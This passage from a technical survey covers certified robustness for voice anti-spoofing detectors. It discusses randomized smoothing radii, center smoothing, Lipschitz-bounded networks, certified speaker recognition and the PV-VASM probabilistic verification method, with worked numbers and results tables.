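The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the recording. A share $p$ of this cloud lies in the part of the input space that the detector calls fake. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud, and some of it may leave that part. The loss is greatest if the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that worst case, the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the recording, and after the shift the share of "fake" verdicts is

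$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This share stays above one half until $\|\delta\|_2$ reaches $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Other researchers have derived radii from differential privacy and from Rényi divergence, but according to *Position* (2025), the worst-case argument has given the best results.

The defender has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. If the detector labels all 10,000 copies fake, and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate, then $p$ is at least 0.99931 and the radius is $3.2\sigma$. With a million copies, all labelled fake, the radius would rise only to about $4.35\sigma$.

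A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict may still be wrong. The smoothed detector may accept a fake with a large radius. If it judges a recording real with radius $R$, the recording could be a fake that someone has perturbed by less than $R$, but the detector would have accepted that fake without the perturbation too.

### Smoothing a one-class score

A one-class detector can average its scores over the noisy copies instead of counting verdicts. The radius for this version is a derivation from a published lemma, not an existing speech defence. Let $\hat s(x)$ be the average score. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $(1+\hat s)/2$ lies between 0 and 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that if a function takes values between 0 and 1, then $\Phi^{-1}$ of its smoothed version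 changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input. A fake therefore stays below the threshold $\tau$ for every perturbation with a norm below

$$R=\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\tau}{2}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\hat s(x)}{2}\right)\right].$$

With an average score of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.55, the certified radius is $\sigma[\Phi^{-1}(0.775)-\Phi^{-1}(0.6)]$, or about $0.50\sigma$. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 noisy copies lowers it to about $0.45\sigma$. The same formula works for SAMO, because the cosine to the nearest of several centres also lies between −1 and 1. It does not work for Mahalanobis distance, which has no upper limit, but voting on the copies' decisions does.

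A result about embeddings gives a similar radius. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that compare an embedding with the average of a few examples from each class. They proved that if every embedding has length 1, the average embedding over noisy copies has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. The centre also has length 1, so the same limit applies to the smoothed score, and closing a gap of 0.35 takes a perturbation with a norm of at least $0.44\sigma$. This is slightly less than the $0.50\sigma$ from the lemma of Salman and colleagues because it assumes the steepest possible slope throughout, whereas the lemma allows for the slope falling as the score moves away from zero. The guarantee no longer holds if the detector rescales the average embedding to length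 1 before scoring it, because a short average can change direction sharply after a small change.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) outputs a different kind of average, roughly the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy embeddings, so a few outliers cannot move it far. If a ball of radius $r$ around this output contains slightly more than a share $\Phi(\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ of the embeddings, then with high probability the perturbation $\delta$ can move the output by at most $3r$. The embedding of a fake with a cosine of 0.2 has to turn about 22 degrees to reach a threshold of 0.55. If 98% of its noisy embeddings lie within 7 degrees of the output, this method would certify a radius of about $2\sigma$, four times that of the averaged score. An encoder that barely reacts to noise therefore gains much more from center smoothing than from averaging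 the score.

Voting certifies an even larger radius when the noisy copies agree. If they all score close to 0.2, the detector rejects every copy at a threshold of 0.55, and voting over 10,000 copies certifies $3.2\sigma$. Averaging would need a mean score of about −0.98 to match this, but OC-Softmax does little to push fakes' scores below 0, and at a mean of 0 averaging certifies only $0.76\sigma$. Averaging can certify a larger radius than voting when the copies disagree. If 55% of them score −0.1 and 45% score 0.56, voting certifies $0.13\sigma$ and averaging about $0.50\sigma$.

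### How loud the noise must be

All these radii are small multiples of $\sigma$, while the noise has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ in a recording with $d$ samples. For four seconds of audio, $\sqrt{d}$ is 253, so even with unanimous votes the noise is about 79 times (38 decibels) as large as the largest perturbation it protects against.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured certified radii for keyword recognition on one-second clips. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.02$, the smoothed recogniser was correct with a nonzero radius on 92.10% of clips, and the median radius was 0.064. They scaled the speech to a root-mean-square amplitude of about 1, so the noise was 34 decibels below the speech and a perturbation at the median radius was 66 decibels below it.

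The median radius was $3.2\sigma$ at all four noise levels tested, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify. The recogniser evidently gave the same answer for every copy of at least half of the certified clips. Its certified accuracy fell only from 92.25% at $\sigma=0.0025$ to 92.10% at $\sigma=0.02$, so it might have tolerated louder noise.

For a spoofing detector with the same unanimous votes, the trade-off on a four-second clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 would be:

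| $\sigma$ | Noise compared with speech | Certified radius | Certified perturbation compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 34 dB quieter | 0.0032 | 72 dB quieter |
| 0.005 | 20 dB quieter | 0.016 | 58 dB quieter |
| 0.05 | Equally loud | 0.16 | 38 dB quieter |
| 0.395 | 18 dB louder | 1.26 | 20 dB quieter |

The last row corresponds to changing every sample by 0.005. Certifying against that change would take noise at about eight times the level of the speech, or fifty times with the averaged score at $0.50\sigma$. Certifying against even the smallest budget in Kassis and Hengartner's transfer test, 0.0005 per sample, would take noise at about 80% of the speech level.

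Longer recordings do not solve this. Park and colleagues certified the same radius for one-second keywords and five-second environmental sounds, but the signal-to-noise ratio was 84 decibels for the first and 91 for the second. The extra length alone would account for the difference, because a longer clip has a larger norm and a fixed radius is a smaller fraction of it. Length also helps an attacker with a per-sample budget, since the norm of the perturbation grows with $\sqrt d$ while the radius stays the same.

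### Can a detector hear a fake through the noise?

Smoothing is useful only if the detector still separates real from fake speech in the noisy copies. A detector that labelled every noisy copy fake would have the maximum certified radius around every fake but would reject all real speech.

Added noise is likely to impair spoofing detectors more than keyword recognisers. A spoken word remains recognisable in moderate noise because its main features are loud, but the traces of synthesis may be faint enough for the same noise to hide them. Noise can also make a clean fake look more natural, as it apparently did for Kassis and Hengartner's OC-Softmax detector.

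Training on noisy speech can help smoothing. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with speaker recognition, describes tolerance of Gaussian noise as the main requirement for smoothing, and reports fine-tuning its speaker recogniser for this purpose. Working with image classifiers, Salman and colleagues searched for perturbations that fool the classifier's average output over noisy copies of an image, then trained on noisy versions of the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images certified as correctly classified under perturbations of norm up to 0.25 from 61% to 73%. Ordinary adversarial training of the underlying classifier gave noticeably worse certificates.

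The choice of attack matters when testing a defence that averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. Searching for one perturbation with a high average loss across the copies is a weaker attack than averaging the outputs first and then computing the loss of that average.

Computing time is another obstacle. Pautov and colleagues needed 4.7 seconds per image at a setting of 100,000 noisy samples, using a small network on a data-centre graphics processor. Olivier and Raj (2021) showed in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that speech transcription can be certified in principle, but they could not run a large model the tens of thousands of times per sentence that certification requires. Detectors built on XLS-R or WavLM would need a similar amount of computation for every recording they certify.

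### Certificates on features

Adding the noise after the detector has turned the waveform into spectral features takes less computation, because there are fewer numbers to perturb and the early processing runs only once. But the resulting radius covers changes to the features, while an attacker changes the waveform.

The size of a change to the waveform does not determine the size of the resulting change in the features. Many spectral features are logarithms of energy, so raising the energy in a nearly silent band from 0.000001 to 0.0001 changes the feature by 4.6, as much as raising it from 0.01 to 1, but takes a much smaller perturbation of the waveform. Reversing the sign of every sample is a huge change to the waveform but leaves the energy in every band the same. A certificate that covers a limited change in the features therefore covers the sign reversal but may not cover the small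 perturbation in the quiet band.

To convert a certified radius in feature space into one for the waveform, the defender would have to divide it by the Lipschitz constant of the feature extraction, which can be very large because the extraction takes a logarithm. Adding noise to the output of a self-supervised encoder has the same limitation, because it would protect only the layers after the encoder.

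On environmental sounds at $\sigma=0.02$, Park and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 68.42% when smoothing the features and 65.53% when smoothing the waveform. These figures do not show that smoothing the features is the better defence, because the two methods certify stability against different kinds of change.

Processing the waveform after adding noise can also lower certified accuracy. Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 reduced certified accuracy on keywords from 92.25% to 80.05% at $\sigma=0.0025$. Because the speech had an amplitude of about 1, clipping mostly cut the speech, and the total change was about 272 times as large as the noise. The certificate is still valid, but it applies to the detector together with the clipping, so the deployed system has to clip in exactly the same way.

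### Certified speaker recognition

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, came close to the one-class case. Their systems identify a speaker by finding the nearest of many enrolled centres. If $g(x)$ is the average embedding over noisy copies, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two nearest centres, they compute

$$\varphi=\frac12+\frac{\langle g(x),\,c_1-c_2\rangle}{2\,\|c_1-c_2\|_2},\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi).$$

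The number $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds one half when the first centre is nearer, so the lemma from Salman and colleagues applies. Korzh and colleagues point out that the method does not directly cover speaker verification, because verification has no second centre. A one-class detector also lacks a second centre, but the formula for a smoothed one-class score uses a threshold instead.

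The tests used three-second recordings with 1,118 enrolled speakers, $\sigma=0.01$ and up to 100,000 noisy copies. The certified radii were a few thousandths. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation at a radius of 0.003 is about 71 decibels quieter than the speech. Certifying one recording took around 30 seconds with one network and 120 seconds with the other.

Smoothing also made the systems less accurate at telling speakers apart, raising the EER from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the second network. If $\sigma=0.01$ reduces accuracy this much in speaker recognition, which depends on fairly strong features of the voice, it could reduce accuracy more in spoofing detection.

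The attacks that Korzh and colleagues tried needed perturbations far larger than the certified radii to do much damage. The true limit probably lies between the two, since a certificate assumes the worst possible network and a stronger attack may exist. They also obtained larger certified radii by smoothing class probabilities instead of embeddings. They say that current methods cannot certify speaker recognition against deepfakes, because a cloned voice is a new recording rather than a small change to an old one.

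### Networks with a bounded slope

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can be certified in a single pass, without added noise. Dividing the gap between the score and the threshold by the constant gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the decision. The signed-distance network from Béthune and colleagues provides this guarantee for one-class image detection, using only normal examples.

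Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that preserves lengths, and then sorts the resulting values within small groups. Neither step can increase the distance between two inputs. Training goes in a loop:

1. Scatter random points across the input space and label them abnormal.
2. Train the network to give normal data high scores and these points low scores.
3. Move the points along the network's gradient towards its current boundary, so that they surround the normal data more closely.
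4. Train again and repeat.

The loss for an example $x$ with label $y$, which is 1 for normal data and −1 for the scattered points, is

$$\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,m-y f(x)\bigr)-y f(x).$$

The first term penalises examples that miss a margin $m$. The second rewards ever-wider gaps between the scores of the two groups, but the limit on the slope stops a score from rising faster than the distance from the boundary. Béthune and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the best network outputs this distance, apart from a constant equal to the margin.

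The guaranteed AUROC assumes that the attacker lowers the score of every normal image and raises the score of every anomaly by the full norm $\varepsilon$. An attacker who only disguises anomalies, such as fake speech, has half the effect. For handwritten digits at a norm of 0.28, this raises the average guarantee from 57.5% to 78.4%. The guarantee also varies widely between digits. At the same norm, with an attacker who alters both normal images and anomalies, it was 96.2% when the normal digit was 1 and 14.1% when it was 2.

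The guarantee had little value on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUROC at a norm of 0.06 was 48.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Béthune and colleagues also tried a dataset called "speech", in which each example is a list of 400 numbers. Their method scored 46.0%, the lowest of 15 methods, but the best scored only 56.0%, so the data may not suit any of them.

A speech version would need a bounded slope from the waveform to the score. Adding a bounded scoring layer to an ordinary wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM encoder would not be enough, because nothing limits the encoder's slope. Developers would have to train a new encoder under the constraint or prove a useful bound for an existing one. Béthune and colleagues note that preserving lengths is easy in fully connected layers but an open problem in convolutions, which most speech networks use.

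The choice of abnormal examples would also have to change. Random points in waveform space sound like noise, and even after they are moved towards the boundary, they may not resemble speech from a good generator. Training on actual fake speech would be more informative, but the detector would no longer learn from bona fide speech alone.

Resynthesised copies that are very close to the real recording limit every certified defence, as they limit adversarial training. If the detector correctly classifies both a recording and its copy, their certified radii can sum to at most the distance between them, however much computing power the defender uses.

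### A bound for randomly drawn changes

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) presents PV-VASM, a method that tests spoofing detectors directly. It covers edits and speech generators that no Euclidean radius could include, but it guarantees only a limit on the probability that a randomly drawn change causes an error.

Take a real recording and an edit with random settings. Let $Z$ be the probability that the detector assigns to "real" after the edit, so the detector errs when $Z<1/2$. The Chernoff bound states that for any negative number $t$,

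$$\Pr[Z<1/2]\le\mathbb E\bigl[e^{t(Z-1/2)}\bigr].$$

It holds because the quantity in brackets is greater than 1 whenever the detector errs and is never negative, so its average is at least the share of errors. For a fake, the signs reverse.

The exact average is unknown, so the tester estimates it. PV-VASM draws $k$ batches of $n$ edits, averages the quantity in each batch, takes the largest of the $k$ averages and divides it by a safety factor $\delta$ such as 0.9. The chance that the result is still too low is at most

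$$\left(1+\frac{n(1-\delta)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-k},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ divided by its mean. With 20 batches of 1,000 edits and $\delta=0.9$, this chance is about 0.0000003 if $c$ is 3, but 15% if $c$ is 10. The method can therefore give a firm answer when the detector reacts similarly to most draws, and may give none when it reacts very differently.

The weak point is $c$, which the tester must estimate from the same draws. Suppose an edit fools the detector completely once in 50,000 draws and otherwise has no effect. About two times in three, a test with 20,000 draws would miss every failure, and $c$ would seem to be zero. Kushnir and colleagues report bounds below 0.00001 with a stated risk of one in a million. Without assumptions about the distribution, however, 20,000 draws with no error support only a bound of about 0.0007 at that risk. This problem affects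 their bounds of 1% and above less.

The test used 300 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set and a two-class detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. The detector had been trained on several collections, including ASVspoof 2019, 2021 and 5, with many of the edits used in the test, at the same or lower strength. The table shows the share of recordings with a confirmed error bound below 1%, and the average bound over all recordings.

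| Random edit | Bound confirmed below 1% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| Volume, narrower range | 98.7% | 0.8% |
| Band-pass filter, narrower range | 95.3% | 3.4% |
| Volume, wider range | 89.3% | 3.7% |
| High-pass filter | 87.3% | 10.7% |
| Change of speed | 84.0% | 3.7% |
| Volume, low-pass filter and Gaussian noise together | 61.7% | 11.4% |
| Change of pitch | 61.3% | 34.9% |
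| Background noise, 15–30 dB | 38.7% | 9.4% |
| Room echo | 8.7% | 25.2% |
| Band-pass filter, wider range | 0.7% | 33.4% |

A low share in the middle column can mean either that the detector is fragile or that the estimate is cautious. For changes of pitch, the method reached its target confidence easily on average, and the recordings that missed the 1% limit had an average bound of about 90%, so the detector probably fails on many of them. For noise and echo, the estimated chance that the bound was too low averaged around 20%, so the method often could not confirm any bound. The noise test also used only 6,000 draws per recording, compared with 20,000 for the other edits. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations can be hard to tell apart.

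For speech generators, each random draw is a whole new recording, with random text and sometimes random voice settings. The bound limits the probability that the detector accepts a fake from that generator. The table lists this bound before and after the detector was trained further on a tenth of the generated speech, with the rest kept for testing.

| Text-to-speech generator | Bound before | Bound after |
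|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| F5 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |

These figures do not rank the generators reliably, because the safety factor differed. Silero's bound was divided by 0.5, which doubled it, while F5's was divided by 0.9. Without this division, the figures before further training would be 25% for Silero and 36% for F5, which reverses their order. After the further training, only the F5 result still met the target risk of one in a million. The estimated risk for ElevenLabs was 0.39%, which many users would still find acceptable.

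In voice cloning, the average bound was 1.5% for XTTS, whose speech was already in the training data, and 41.7% for F5. Further training lowered these bounds to 0.8% and 35.3%. As with text-to-speech, a bound for one generator gives no guarantee for another.

An attacker does not have to rely on a single random draw. If each recording from Vosk had the full 6.9% chance of acceptance, an attacker who submitted ten independent recordings would get at least one accepted about half the time. An attacker who sees scores can also search for the edit settings that work best against the detector, and gradient attacks are not among the tested edits. PV-VASM is therefore better suited to predicting errors in ordinary use than to assessing security against a determined attacker. It could test a one-class detector in the same way, with the rescaled score as $Z$ and the detector's own threshold in place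 of 1/2.

For an edit with few settings, smoothing can provide a worst-case guarantee from random samples. Korzh and colleagues suggest extending it to such edits by using different smoothing distributions. Volume is the simplest example. Turning a recording down by a tenth changes its level by less than one decibel, yet in the four-second example the change has a Euclidean norm of 1.26, too large for any practical waveform certificate. Suppose the defender instead varies the volume of each copy at random, with a standard deviation of 2 decibels. Each copy then needs one random number instead of 64,000, so the penalty for length disappears. If the detector classifies all 10,000 copies as fake, the majority verdict holds for every volume change up to 6.4 decibels in either direction, as long as no samples clip. The certificate would not cover a fade, or a volume change combined with a perturbation.
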